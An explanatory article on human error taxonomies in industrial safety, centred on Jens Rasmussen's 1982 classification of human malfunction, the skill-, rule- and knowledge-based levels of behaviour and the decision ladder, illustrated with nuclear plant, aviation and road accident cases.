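# Human error taxonomies in industrial installations and Rasmussen's 1982 classification of human malfunction

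## Why industrial safety researchers began to classify human error

A human error taxonomy is a set of categories for describing what people did, or failed to do, before an accident or near miss. Safety specialists use these categories to sort records of past incidents and to estimate how often similar events will happen elsewhere. One of the most widely taught taxonomies came from Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. In *Human errors*, Rasmussen (1982) defined human error, sorted human behaviour into types and related these to the mechanisms by which people go wrong. He also allowed for the effects of motivation and physical condition. The "human malfunction" in his subtitle is his term for human performance that did not fit what the task required, whoever or whatever was responsible. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* (2021), a review of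 the field, lists the article among the works that gave many people in safety-critical industries their basic education in the subject.

Rasmussen (1997) recalled in *Risk management in a dynamic society* that the Risø work began in control engineering, with the design of control and safety systems for hazardous process plants. When the group compared its results with accident records, it turned its attention to the interface between people and machines, and the engineers found that they needed psychology.

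### What automation left for people to do

Nuclear plants of the 1970s relied heavily on automatic protection. Instruments measured temperatures, pressures and flows, and the safety system automatically shut the process down when one of these passed its limit. In *Notes on human factors problems in process plant reliability and safety prediction*, Taylor and Rasmussen (1976) explained that automatic systems handled unexpected tasks at unpredictable moments, while people kept the work that a plant can schedule and train for, such as supervision, testing and maintenance. Operators also had to run the process so that the safety system did not trip needlessly. Taylor and Rasmussen thought this was a good arrangement, provided that operators could check the effects of their own actions.

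Rasmussen and Pedersen (1982), in *Formalized Search Strategies for Human Risk Contributions*, gave little weight to simple slips on running equipment, because people often correct them at once and an uncorrected slip does about the same harm as an ordinary component failure. They worried much more about errors in testing, calibrating and repairing the safety systems, and about operators who misunderstand an emergency and interfere with the automatic protection. A fault that a repair crew leaves in a standby generator can stay hidden for a long time, because the generator sits idle until it is needed. Emergencies also call for actions that nobody performs often enough to keep up the skill.

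Such errors matter out of proportion to their number because engineers make plants safe by placing several independent safeguards one behind another, a policy called defence in depth. Suppose that each of two safeguards fails once in a thousand demands. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together once in a million demands. Now suppose that a single maintenance mistake disables both once in ten thousand demands. The joint failure is then about a hundred times as likely, though neither safeguard is noticeably less reliable on its own.

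Taylor and Rasmussen took an example from US reactor records. At 8.10 staff received permission for a test that included inspecting one of the plant's two diesel generators. At 8.20 a foreman overlooked the test and let another crew take the second generator out of service to add oil. Although both jobs were routine and nothing had broken, the plant had neither generator available for 45 minutes.

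### Risk analysis and its missing numbers

Engineers use probabilistic risk analysis to estimate how likely such combinations are. The analyst chooses an event that must not happen, such as the loss of cooling to a reactor, and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it, drawing them as a fault tree. The analyst then assigns a probability to each failure at the bottom of the tree. Where several independent failures must coincide, their probabilities are multiplied. Where any one failure is enough and all are rare, adding the probabilities gives a good approximation. An event tree traces a first fault forward to its possible outcomes.

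The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traces the approach to F. R. Farmer, who proposed in the early 1960s to judge reactor safety by the reliability of the equipment that limits the consequences of a fault. The first major application of the approach was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the risk that American nuclear power stations posed to the public.

A calculation of this kind needs a figure for every human action and mechanical part involved. The NRC's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) gave failure rates for pumps, valves, relays and diesels, and presented human error in the same format, as a probability per action. The analysts could use wide ranges because they only needed an answer correct to within about a factor of ten, but they had hardly any data on human error from which to set those ranges. Abul Faraj (1979), in a university thesis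 on errors in nuclear plants, pointed out that no database of human error rates in such plants existed and that the Reactor Safety Study had to take its figures from other industries.

Human reliability analysis, the branch of risk analysis that deals with people, developed in the 1960s. According to Simon French, its practitioners at first treated a person like any other component, whose failure they could trace through a fault tree. Analysts still lacked adequate data on human error after the Reactor Safety Study. When Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann drafted a handbook of error probabilities for the NRC in 1980, most of their figures were either extrapolations, some from only marginally related measurements, or their own best judgement. They called this "a regrettable state of affairs" and hoped for a large bank of data from real plants.

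Plants did have one record of what their own staff had done, the event report, which is a written account of an abnormal occurrence. The American version, the Licensee Event Report, is a standard form with a checklist and space for free-text comments. *Analysis of Human Error Trends at the Pickering A Nuclear Generating Station* counted 1,374 event reports filed by staff at that Canadian station between January 1970 and July 1979. It attributed 550 of them, or 40 per cent, to human error, though the sorting was somewhat subjective. Rasmussen and Pedersen also saw event reports as feedback on the risk analysis, because each occurrence either belongs to the risk that the analysts have already calculated or shows that they overlooked something.

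The reports provide little evidence about people. Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen (1981) observed in *Notes on human performance analysis* that a routine report typically covers only one critical decision, the "human error" that somebody took to be the cause, and so records only a small part of a long and complicated interaction. The reports are also a biased sample, since an operator who notices a slip and corrects it on the spot generates no report. A count of reports therefore measures how often errors go uncorrected rather than how often people make them.

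### Omission and commission

An analyst has to define the kinds of error before counting them. Swain and Guttmann classified errors by what happened to the task. A person makes an error of omission by failing to perform the task or one of its steps, and an error of commission by performing it incorrectly. They also listed separately three kinds of error that they regarded as forms of commission: performing an act that was not part of the task, performing a step out of order, and performing a step too early or too late.

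Taylor and Rasmussen's case files contain both main kinds of error, omission and commission. Several reports describe errors of omission in which staff failed to close test valves again after a test. In a case of commission, an operator starting up a plant saw the temperature of the primary cooling system fall too low. The operator should have switched off the secondary cooling pumps but switched off the primary pumps instead, and the plant shut down automatically.

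The labels have an obvious attraction for engineers. Anyone with the written procedure in hand can see which step is missing or wrong, without guessing at what went on in somebody's head. They also suit Swain's method of calculation, which divides a job into small steps and attaches a probability to each. For a single step the method gives, roughly,

*P*(error stands) = *P*(wrong cue or wrong act) × *P*(missing the sign that it was wrong).

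In a hypothetical example, if an operator throws the wrong switch once in 1,000 attempts and overlooks the indicator lamp one time in ten, an uncorrected error occurs once in 10,000 attempts.

But the label leaves out the circumstances that may explain the pump error. The operator was talking to a colleague on the telephone. The controls for the two sets of pumps were far apart on the console, so a clumsy reach is an unlikely explanation. The plant also had a special routine in which the operator switched the primary pumps on and off while on the telephone to someone adjusting the valves in the basement. Taylor and Rasmussen asked whether the call had led the operator to slip into that routine without consciously deciding to, but they could not prove it. If they were right, the remedy would involve telephones and routines, and advising operators to take more care with switches would not address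 the cause.

In *Classification system for reporting events involving human malfunctions*, Rasmussen, Pedersen and colleagues (1981) based a general objection on this kind of case. They wrote that meaningful error frequencies require separating spontaneous human variability from people's psychologically normal reactions to outside events or to changes in their work. Sorting errors by omission, commission and timing does not separate the two. The distinction matters for estimating error rates as well as for fairness. If a slip is spontaneous, its frequency depends on how often people do the task, and an analyst can apply the rate from one plant to another. If a telephone call triggered the slip, its frequency also depends on how often the telephone rings, so the rate in one control room is a poor guide to the rate in a quieter one.

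A normal reaction that leads to an error can be a sensible one. In the 1976 notes, Rasmussen gave the example of a power station instruction to disconnect load, to save the generator, whenever the frequency meter showed less than 58 cycles per second. An operator who has only seen such readings from faulty meters may reasonably learn to recalibrate the meter instead. According to the notes, a station lost a generator this way during the American blackout of 1965. The operator had formally omitted a step, but did so by replacing the official task with one that past experience supported.

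Swain would have agreed with most of this. He and Guttmann held that most errors in a plant come from the design of the work situation, and that an investigator who finds an unused procedure should ask why nobody used it. Swain and Rasmussen disagreed about when the analysis should take the situation into account. In Swain's method, an expert starts with a standard error rate and then adjusts it for factors such as stress and training. Rasmussen thought this was acceptable for familiar tasks that people keep up by practice, but unsound for rare ones. He argued that doing a task by reflex in daily work and reasoning it out in an emergency are different mental processes, and that no multiplier can convert the failure rate of one into that of the other. If that is so, the record of an error has to include the mental process from the start.

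### From the Risø notes to the 1982 article

The 1976 notes already contained a plan to study how operators behave, build a model of that behavior, use the model to classify cases of error, and collect data on that basis. Taylor and Rasmussen had a rough list of classes from their own cases, such as the operator who blames an alarming reading on a faulty instrument, or who confuses two similar pieces of equipment that stand close together. They conceded that, without a theory of the operator behind it, such a list would lump together errors with different mechanisms, which was their complaint about the older schemes.

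In 1980, Rasmussen published a preliminary analysis of 200 American event reports and used it to develop a model of operator performance and a first set of typical error mechanisms. By then, the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had made control rooms a public concern, and the Risø researchers feared that designers would respond to each spectacular failure with piecemeal repairs.

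Rasmussen and colleagues proposed the scheme in a paper for a meeting of experts on human error data, held on 10–12 March 1981. The expert group was part of the Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations, which is a standing committee of the Nuclear Energy Agency of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to Clausner's *Coping with Human Factors in Nuclear Power Plants*. Rasmussen and O. M. Pedersen came from Risø, G. Mancini from the European Commission's research centre at Ispra in Italy, A. Carnino and M. Griffon from the French atomic energy commission, and P. Gagnolet from the power company Electricité de France. In June, Hollnagel and colleagues published charts of questions to guide an analyst through the categories. Rasmussen's article followed in 1982 in the *Journal of Occupational Accidents*, which had readers beyond the nuclear industry.

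The proposal began by remarking that discussion of error taxonomies seemed to be "an everlasting activity among human factors specialists", with several not very successful attempts behind it. It explained this by arguing that the right structure for a taxonomy depends on what people want to use it for. Leplat and Rasmussen (1984), in *Analysis of Human Errors in Industrial Incidents and Accidents*, later gave an example from workshops and building sites, where safety authorities collected brief reports that served management and insurers. Statistical analysis of those reports typically yielded advice that is very hard to act on, such as better education or more effective maintenance.

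Rasmussen and colleagues had two purposes in classifying human error. The first was to improve the design of work, including the displays and controls people use to operate machines. Computers were changing control rooms quickly, and a record that someone omitted the seventh step of a procedure loses its value when that procedure is dropped. It is more useful to record that the person acted out of habit when the situation called for thought, because that may still apply in a future control room. The second purpose was to estimate error rates for risk analysis, so the group made its categories compatible with the European database of component failures then under development at Ispra.

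Design requires a good account of what the person was thinking, while counting requires classes that different reporters will use in the same way, and few plant staff had training in psychology. As a compromise, the group described each event under many separate headings, or facets, instead of giving it a single label from a hierarchy. There were 24 categories, 12 of them about people. Plant staff would record what anyone could observe, such as who was working, where and on what task, and specialists would judge the mental processes and causes, with interviews where necessary. The group expected to revise the classes as data came in and cared more about the structure than about any one entry.

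The second purpose proved harder to achieve. Rasmussen later complained that databases of human error still did not exist after considerable spending on research. Data collection continues. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *ICDE Topical Report* (2025), published under the same committee, deals with human failures that occur before an accident starts and affect several components through a common cause. That description would fit the two diesel generators.

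## What counts as a human malfunction

Rasmussen used "malfunction" to describe a relation between a person and a task. Leplat and Rasmussen treated human errors as misfits between people and machines, in which a person's performance varies more than the task can tolerate. Suppose a technician sets a valve by hand to within 5 per cent of the target. That is good work if the process tolerates 10 per cent. If the plant then installs equipment that tolerates only 2 per cent, the technician begins to produce malfunctions without working any differently. The plant can remove the misfit by training the technician or fitting a finer control, so identifying a misfit does not show whether the person or the equipment should change.

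Rasmussen and colleagues preface their list of the mental steps that can go wrong with a warning, beginning with "Beware", that a malfunction in one of these steps does not necessarily imply a failure by the person. The list covers only which step went wrong, and the analyst enters the cause under a separate heading. If a supervisor orders an operator away from the desk and an alarm then goes unanswered, the analyst records that the operator did not respond to the alarm, and separately that the operator was absent under orders. This lets the analyst record the missed response without assuming carelessness before anyone has looked into the cause.

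### Why most deviations never become errors

The argument for the misfit definition starts from the premise that human behaviour always varies. Nobody does a job in exactly the same way twice, and this variation has some value to a plant. Massaiu (2006), in *Human error and models of behaviour*, described errors as an essential part of learning and linked them to exploration and adaptation.

The next premise is that people notice and correct most of their own deviations. Massaiu treated this as an established finding of safety research and cited René Amalberti's estimate that about one human error in 1,000 has unacceptably severe consequences. That figure can only be rough, because event reports miss corrected slips. The low rate is also partly due to barriers in the equipment, which can return a system to a safe state even when the person has not noticed the error.

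To correct a deviation, a person has to see it and be able to undo it before it does harm. Leplat and Rasmussen called these conditions observability and reversibility, and described a workplace that does not allow immediate correction as "unkind". A technician who leaves a test valve closed could reopen it in seconds, but may get no sign that anything is wrong. A crane driver who releases a load too early sees the mistake at once but cannot undo it. In the 1981 reporting scheme, the reporter marks under "potential for self-correction" whether the malfunction was not immediately observable or not immediately reversible.

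If these premises hold, a deviation is recorded as an "error" mainly when the workplace prevents the worker from correcting it, so error counts reflect working conditions as well as the worker's performance.

### Four test cases

The same slip can produce different error counts on two different controls. Suppose an operator presses the wrong one of two adjacent buttons once in 1,000 attempts. On one panel, the wrong button starts a pump and lights a lamp, and nine times out of ten the operator notices and switches the pump off in time. On the other panel, the wrong button empties a tank, and nobody can put the contents back. Over 10,000 attempts on each panel, the operator slips about ten times, but the plant records about one error on the first panel and ten on the second.

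Swain's method predicts an error rate from the chance of making a slip and the chance of failing to notice it. An analyst who starts from event reports has only the resulting error rate, and cannot separate the two chances without studying the task. Rasmussen and colleagues therefore wanted anyone estimating error rates from reports to examine how easily people doing the task can detect their own mistakes.

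The plant could halve the number of recorded errors on the first panel either by halving the slip rate or by installing a better lamp that raises the rate of correction from 90 to 95 per cent. The lamp is probably the safer investment because, as Leplat and Rasmussen observed, asking people to try harder has only a limited effect.

False instrument readings make it harder to decide what counts as a human malfunction. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes an airliner that caught fire in the wing area in 1991 while climbing through bad weather at night. The cockpit displays did not indicate a fire, but they produced 54 warning messages, many of them contradictory. The pilots worked through more than 20 emergency checklists and suspected an engine that was running normally. They learned of the fire from air traffic control only after touching down, and everyone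 got out safely.

This was a malfunction under the misfit definition because the task required the crew to identify the aircraft's state, and they got it wrong. An analyst would record false information as the cause and nothing against the pilots. It still sounds odd to say that the crew malfunctioned when they acted sensibly on what their instruments showed. The statement is correct in Rasmussen's terminology, but a reader who skips the warning will think the crew is being blamed.

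Rasmussen's approach differs from the older one of omission and commission when an operator correctly follows a wrong procedure. If the operator carries out every written step and the plant gets worse, an analyst using the older approach finds no error, because the actions match the procedure. Under Rasmussen's approach, the analyst compares the actions with what the plant needed and finds a malfunction. The analyst can then look for its origin in the work of whoever wrote the procedure, because the 1981 list of tasks includes writing and revising procedures. Woods and colleagues gave the example of a nuclear plant fault whose early symptoms resemble those of another fault that has its own procedure. Operators have to go beyond the written procedures to handle the incident.

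The reverse case is a breach of procedure that prevents an accident. In a flight simulator study that Woods and colleagues recounted, the experimenters gave each crew an underfilled fuel tank with a dead gauge. They expected crews to feed fuel to the engines in the standard way and so lose an engine and hydraulic power. All but one of the crews did so. The remaining flight engineer learned that the gauge was dead and chose a non-standard arrangement in case of further trouble, and none of the planned failures occurred. His choice was an error by the measure of standard practice, although it served the needs of the flight well. Woods and colleagues still saw a risk in it, since he had practised the arrangement less and might have mishandled it.

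A successful breach of procedure would probably not appear in a plant's files. In the question guide that Hollnagel and colleagues drew up, the analyst checks whether the operator's goal agreed with plant policy and whether the actions served that goal. If every answer is yes, the guide ends with a successful action and "no event report". The files therefore mainly record breaches that went badly, and an investigator who reads only the files cannot tell how often breaches help.

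Both procedure cases depend on what "the task" means. It may be the written instruction or the purpose it serves, and an act can fit one but not the other. Hollnagel and colleagues acknowledged that any malfunction presupposes a normal, planned or expected act with which the analyst compares the event. The definition does not by itself specify which act to use.

### Where an investigation stops

The analyst also has to decide how far back to look, because every event has earlier conditions, which have earlier conditions of their own. Rasmussen argued in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that the causes people identify after an accident depend on a pragmatic stop rule, a practical and often unstated decision about when to end the search. Leplat and Rasmussen described the rule that engineers typically follow for equipment. The engineers trace a breakdown to a part that is easy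 to replace and call the failure of that part the cause. They ask how the part was designed or made only if something unusual turns up.

Accident investigations tend to stop when they reach a person. Rasmussen and colleagues explained that it is difficult to continue tracing causes "through" a human performance. To explain a decision, an investigator must reconstruct what somebody saw, knew and expected at the time, whereas an engineer can cut open a broken pump. Human error is also an easy explanation to accept, because everyone accepts that people make mistakes. Woods and colleagues added that a hazardous system usually has a few clearly identified people at its controls, who are close to the accident in time and place and formally responsible for preventing it. Rasmussen later complained that investigators typically found the "root cause" in the person directly involved, such as the pilot,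 process operator or train driver.

What counts as a cause also depends on what the investigator compares the event with. Woods and colleagues used the example of a fire. When a dropped cigarette sets a room alight, nobody names oxygen as the cause, because rooms always contain it. But people would name oxygen if the fire broke out in a laboratory from which experimenters had deliberately excluded it. Similarly, an investigator who takes the design of a control room for granted will look for what the operator did differently that day.

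Stop rules also affect statistics on human error. According to Massaiu, Hollnagel reviewed surveys from 1960 to 1990 and found that their estimates of the share of incidents due to human error ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent. The surveys covered different industries and kinds of work, which explains part of the spread, but Massaiu thought that estimates would still differ widely within one industry because specialists do not agree on what human error means. A survey that traces causes only as far as the operator will give a different figure from one that continues to the equipment, and one that continues to the equipment's designers may count their mistakes as human error too.

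### The lorry accident

Leplat and Rasmussen analysed a road accident to show how an analyst can avoid settling on a single cause. A lorry driver has orders to deliver a cargo. His usual lorry has broken down, so he takes an unfamiliar replacement, which is overloaded and has faulty brakes. Road repairs have closed his normal route, and the detour includes an unexpectedly steep slope. He loses control on the slope, fails to follow a bend and hits a wall, severely injuring himself.

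They mapped the accident as a tree of variations, adapting a method from the French national institute for occupational safety research. The analyst first lists everything that differed from the normal, successful way of doing the job, and then links the items. An arrow from X to Y means that Y would not have happened without X. Where several items lead to Y together, each of them was necessary. In outline, the lorry accident looks like this:

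- usual lorry breaks down → driver takes the replacement lorry
- inadequate maintenance → faulty brakes on the replacement lorry
- road repairs → detour → steep slope
- steep slope, overload and faulty brakes → loss of control → collision → injury

The tree resembles the fault trees of risk analysis, but it describes one accident that happened, so it contains no alternative routes to the outcome. It also leaves out normal conditions, such as the lorry's movement. The links depend on the analyst's judgement about what would have happened otherwise. If a lorry with those brakes would have crashed on that slope even with a legal load, the overload does not belong in the tree.

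If the links in the tree are right, the accident needed every item, so the tree gives no reason to single out one as *the* cause. The stop rule determines which item is called the cause. Leplat and Rasmussen suggested the remedies below, among others.

| Where the analyst stops | The "cause" | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| On the slope | The driver lost control | Practical training in emergency driving |
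| At departure | The driver accepted a lorry with faulty brakes | Alarms for worn brakes, regular inspection |
| At loading | The lorry was overloaded | Overload alarm, changes in company policy and pay |
| In the workshop | Maintenance was inadequate | Reorganisation of the maintenance department |
| In the transport office | The driver got an unsuitable replacement | New rules for allocating lorries |
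| At the manufacturer | The lorry did not protect its driver | Safety belt, a body that absorbs impact |

An investigator may attribute the same accident to the driver's error or to a management failure, depending on whether the search for causes stops at the slope or continues back to the workshop. The misfit definition explains why the driver's part looks so small once earlier causes are included. He took a replacement lorry and followed a detour, ordinary acts that would have done no harm on another day. He had no clear sign of how heavy the load was, and by the time he discovered the combined effect of load and brakes on the slope, he could no longer undo his earlier choices. The proposed alarms would have made the danger observable while it was still reversible.

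Leplat and Rasmussen wanted analysts to ask where a change would break the sequence, rather than what caused the accident. Each item in the tree was necessary for the accident, so removing any one of them would have prevented it. But an analyst can easily think of dozens of changes for a single accident, and some, such as a gentler slope, would help nobody on any other road. Leplat and Rasmussen proposed comparing the trees of many similar accidents and keeping only the changes that would help repeatedly. The comparison works only if every analyst starts at the same kind of event and traces causes back to the same stage, which means fixing the stop rule in advance.

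They also looked for the person best placed to make each change. An experienced driver handles the lorry largely by habit and is unlikely to work out how slope and load interact, so a lecture on the subject would achieve little. The people who plan schedules, set pay or design vehicles make their decisions more deliberately, and better information is more likely to influence them. The method takes effort because routine accident reports rarely describe normal work, so the analyst has to learn about it from people who do the job or supervise it.

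### Hindsight and the choice of standard

Anyone who draws such a tree already knows that the lorry hit the wall. Woods and colleagues objected that "human error" is a judgement people make in hindsight, through a social and psychological process, and that people with different purposes will judge the same event differently. *Perspectives on Human Error*, by Woods and Cook, gives the example of the astronomer Maskelyne, who dismissed his assistant Kinnebrook in 1796 because Kinnebrook's observations did not match his own. The astronomer Bessel later studied the case and found systematic factors behind the imprecision. Maskelyne had used his own observations as the standard, so any discrepancy counted as Kinnebrook's error.

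Experiments support the claim that knowing the outcome distorts judgement, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described historical events to participants, told some of them how the events had ended, and asked everyone to estimate how likely each possible ending had been. Those who were told an ending rated it as more likely than those who were not, even when he told them to answer as if they did not know it. He gave different endings to different groups, so the effect did not arise merely because one ending was more probable. In later studies, people also misremembered their own predictions.

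In related experiments on how people judge the quality of a decision, researchers give two groups the same account of what somebody did, but with a bad outcome for one group and a neutral outcome for the other. Woods and colleagues cited a 1991 study in which anaesthesiologists consistently rated care as substandard when the patient had fared badly and rated identical care as acceptable when the patient had not. Army officers judging the decisions of a hypothetical colleague showed the same tendency. Warning people about the bias does not seem to help, but asking them to explain how other outcomes could have happened does reduce it.

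These results are a good reason to distrust a judgment of error made only after an accident, but they do not show that there is no right answer about whether someone erred. Anyone who calls the anaesthesiologists' ratings biased assumes that identical care deserves identical ratings, and therefore that reviewers can judge care by a standard that excludes the outcome.

Massaiu defended the term "human error" against researchers, Hollnagel among them, who had concluded that there is no such thing. He argued that an error is a divergence from a standard, and that the concept remains useful if the analyst says which standard applies. He also separated the description of an act, the standard, the judgement, the causes and the responsibility, which investigators often run together. In one of his examples, an operator opened a valve at a time when the standard required it to be closed, so the judgement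 is that the operator opened it wrongly. The causes were that the operator meant to open a neighbouring valve and that the two switches were close together. Massaiu attributed responsibility to the design of the workplace. The operator's act is still an error, but calling it one does not blame the operator.

Woods and colleagues agreed with part of this, since they wanted anyone who calls an action erroneous to state the standard explicitly. But they doubted that a good standard is usually available. Complex work rarely has a complete model of how to do it correctly, and written procedures leave much to judgment. They quoted a nuclear emergency instruction to stop all unnecessary pumps, which requires the operator to decide which pumps are unnecessary. A senior anaesthesiologist replied, "Our policy is to do the right thing," when asked about hospital policy on emergency Caesarean sections.

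Massaiu's reply therefore succeeds more fully for some tasks than for others. A plant can require, before any accident, that technicians reopen the test valves after a test, and an investigator who applies that rule has little room for hindsight. But it cannot specify in advance how operators should interpret every combination of alarms, so the investigator has to supply part of that standard after the accident.

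For such cases Woods and colleagues recommended asking people with the same training and experience what they would have done at each point, given only the information available then. If competent colleagues who do not know the outcome would have done the same, the investigator has grounds to look for causes beyond the individual. The method needs expert judges and a detailed record of what the person could see. It also compares actions with current practice, so the colleagues will approve of a bad habit if the whole profession shares it.

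## Skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour

An investigator who asks what competent colleagues would have done needs some idea of how competent people work. An operator with ten years at the same plant does much of the job by habit, follows remembered rules for most of the rest, and stops to think only when a situation is unfamiliar. Rasmussen based his classification on these three levels of control, which he called skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour.

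### How the levels differ

At the skill-based level, a person forms an intention and then carries it out smoothly and automatically, without consciously controlling the parts of the action. Handwriting and cycling are examples. People usually cannot explain how they do such things or what information they rely on.

At the rule-based level, a person recognises a situation and carries out a sequence of routines according to a stored rule. The rule may come from experience, a colleague or a written procedure, or the person may have worked it out earlier. People can usually state the rule, but they often do not think about the goal, because the situation brings the rule to mind.

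Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no stored rule fits. The person then has to set a goal, think of possible plans and compare their effects with the goal, either by trying the plans or by predicting their effects. Prediction requires a mental model, the person's internal picture of how the parts of a system affect one another. The name "knowledge-based" can mislead because habits and rules also contain knowledge. Here it refers to reasoning from a mental model, which experts do less in their daily work than beginners do.

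Rasmussen matched each level with a way of using information. A *signal* is a continuous quantity, such as a distance or a speed, that guides a movement from moment to moment and has no further meaning. A *sign* prompts or modifies a familiar act through convention or past experience. A *symbol* represents something in the person's mental model, which the person can use to reason and calculate. One instrument can provide all three, because the type depends on how the person uses the reading.

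Suppose an operator manually controls the inflow to a water tank that feeds a boiler. When the needle of the level gauge drifts below its mark, the operator turns a knob until the needle returns to the mark. This is skill-based behaviour, with the operator using the gap between needle and mark as a signal.

Later the level drops to 40 per cent while a pump is drawing water from the tank. The operator has learned to open an extra supply valve when this happens. If the pump is off, the same reading usually means the gauge has drifted, and the operator recalibrates it. In both cases the reading is a sign and the behaviour is rule-based. The operator does not need to know why a rule works, but a rule does not help in situations it does not cover.

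Now suppose that the extra valve is open, the gauge is sound and the level is still falling. The operator has no rule for this and has to consider where the water is going. The water in the tank changes according to a simple balance:

area of tank × rate of change of level = inflow − outflow − leakage.

The tank has an area of 10 square metres and its level is falling by 1 millimetre a second, so it is losing 10 litres a second. The meters show 20 litres a second flowing in and 15 flowing out. The balance is −10 = 20 − 15 − leakage, so the leakage is 15 litres a second. Unless a meter is wrong, water is escaping somewhere between the two meters. In working this out, the operator has used the level reading as a symbol, which is knowledge-based behaviour.

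People find it hard to move from signs to symbols, partly because they keep looking for a rule. An operator from Three Mile Island told a congressional hearing that the crew had still been trying to work out which procedure to follow, although none existed for their situation.

### Familiarity decides the level

Hollnagel and colleagues pointed out that an activity can demand careful planning from one person and be a habit for another. In the tank example, a trainee who has never seen the water level fall while the pump is running may need the water balance to decide on the extra valve. An operator who has already dealt with several leaks in the same pipe may recognise the pattern and shut off the pipe by rule. An analyst therefore cannot tell the level of behaviour from the job description and has to find out how familiar the situation was to the person who faced it.

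People also move down through the levels as they learn. Rasmussen compared his scheme with the psychologist Paul Fitts's stages of learning, in which a learner first thinks about each step, then forms associations, and finally performs the skill automatically.

Designers can misjudge how familiar a situation will look to the people in it. *Framing Automation and Human Error*, by van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), gives the example of MCAS, a system on the Boeing 737 MAX that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. Designers and test pilots expected crews to handle a failure of the system through rule-based behaviour, following an existing checklist. But the instrument failures that triggered MCAS also set off many other alarms, so the pilots were already diagnosing several problems when it began to act.

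### Levels of behaviour and types of error

The three levels describe how people control their behaviour, and most behaviour at every level succeeds. Rasmussen's 1982 article kept the levels separate from types of error. Writers on safety, however, often present the levels as three kinds of error. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation, for instance, called them an "error-type classification" that the British psychologist James Reason had adopted. In the same article, Reason himself said more carefully that he had used Rasmussen's framework to distinguish three error types, which he then defined.

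Confusing the two leads people to misread statistics. Researchers who apply the levels to accidents sometimes find many skill-based errors, which is puzzling if automatic behaviour is as reliable as psychologists generally believe. *Skills, rules and knowledge in aircraft maintenance* examined 99 errors reported by 72 aircraft mechanics and proposed that the large numbers mainly reflect how many opportunities for such errors a workplace offers.

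For example, suppose that in each shift a mechanic performs 1,000 skill-based acts with an error rate of one in 1,000, 50 rule-based acts with a rate of one in 200, and two knowledge-based acts with a rate of one in ten. Over 20 shifts, the mechanic would make about 20 skill-based errors, five rule-based errors and four knowledge-based errors. Most of the errors would be skill-based, even though the mechanic is a hundred times more likely to make an error in a knowledge-based act than in a skill-based one.

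The confusion also hides cases in which someone works at the wrong level. For example, the operator might keep opening the extra valve while water pours out of a broken pipe, applying the rule correctly but not noticing that it no longer fits. Calling this a "rule-based error" would suggest that the rule was faulty or badly carried out. Rasmussen (1976), in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, thought that this was the typical difficulty in process plants. He wrote that operators can usually do what an emergency requires, but he doubted whether the actual working conditions would prompt them to think in the appropriate way.

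### The decision ladder

The three levels describe how a person controls an act, but not which decisions it involves. To describe those decisions, Rasmussen used a second model, the decision ladder, which sets out the mental steps between noticing a need to act and acting. He explained an early version in detail in *The human data processor as a system component* (1974). He found the steps by asking what a novice would have to do, assuming that practised people start from the same sequence and learn to skip parts of it.

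At the leaking tank, the full sequence might run as follows.

| Step | Question for the operator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Does something need attention? | The low-level alarm sounds |
| Observation | What is going on? | The operator reads the level, the flow meters and the valve positions |
| Identification | What lies behind it? | The water balance points to a leak |
| Interpretation | What will the effect be? | The boiler will soon run short of water |
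| Evaluation | Which goal comes first? | Protecting the boiler comes before keeping up production |
| Choice of target state | What state should the plant be in? | The boiler at low power, with water from a reserve tank |
| Choice of task | What change will achieve that? | Reduce the heat and switch from one tank to the other |
| Procedure | How, and in what order? | Turn down the burners, open the reserve valve, close off the leaking tank |
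| Execution | | The operator moves the controls in that order |

Each step ends in what Rasmussen called a state of knowledge, such as "the tank is leaking", and the next step starts from it. He drew the sequence as a ladder with two legs. The operator climbs one leg while analysing the situation, working from instrument readings to their consequences. He or she then comes down the other while planning, working from a goal to movements of particular controls. Evaluation is at the top, where the operator's thinking is furthest from the details of the equipment.

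An operator can identify a problem well enough to act on it without finding the broken part. Rasmussen gave the example of a plant that is heating up because more power is going in than the cooling can remove. Once the operator knows that this balance is upset, they can restore it by reducing the power, whatever the cause. The search for the faulty component calls for a different kind of reasoning and can wait until the plant is stable, when there is usually more time.

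Interpretation and evaluation can be especially hard because one fault may affect production, the risk of damage and the operator's other work at once. The best response for one may be bad for another. The operator then has to judge what the employer really expects regarding cost and caution, which the instruments do not show.

### How practised people skip steps

Experienced operators rarely go through every stage of the ladder. When Rasmussen analysed a record of an operator starting up a power station boiler, he often found only three stages: recognising the state of the plant, naming the task and carrying it out. Sometimes the operator first sensed from a feel for the process that it was time for a certain task, then glanced at the panel only to check whether the plant was ready.

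Rasmussen described two kinds of short cut. In one, a single mental activity produces a result that belongs further along the ladder. For example, the operator looks at the panel and sees that the tank is leaking without first noting the separate readings. In the other, one state of knowledge brings up another by association. An operator who notices that the tank is low during pumping thinks of the extra valve without any reasoning in between. The most extreme short cut runs straight from activation to execution. An operator who strongly expects a certain task may respond to the alarm with a prepared action and take in no further information.

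Leplat and Rasmussen explained that highly practised, skill-based routines do not activate the decision ladder at all, while rule-based behaviour bypasses its upper steps. Only knowledge-based behaviour uses the full ladder. A safety measure therefore has to support a step the person actually takes, which is why Leplat and Rasmussen saw little use in explaining slopes and loads to the experienced lorry driver.

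Short cuts save mental effort. An operator who consciously worked through every step for every reading could not keep up with the plant. Rasmussen pictured the mind as two cooperating processors. The conscious one is flexible but slow, and handles little at a time. The subconscious one handles many things in parallel, which is how a driver can steer through heavy traffic while talking. It runs familiar routines and alerts the conscious processor when something unexpected happens.

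Suppose that a low tank level during pumping means ordinary use 999 times in 1,000 and a leak once, and that checking the water balance takes 30 seconds. An operator who checked every time would spend more than eight hours checking for each leak found. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a leak can do before somebody notices it another way.

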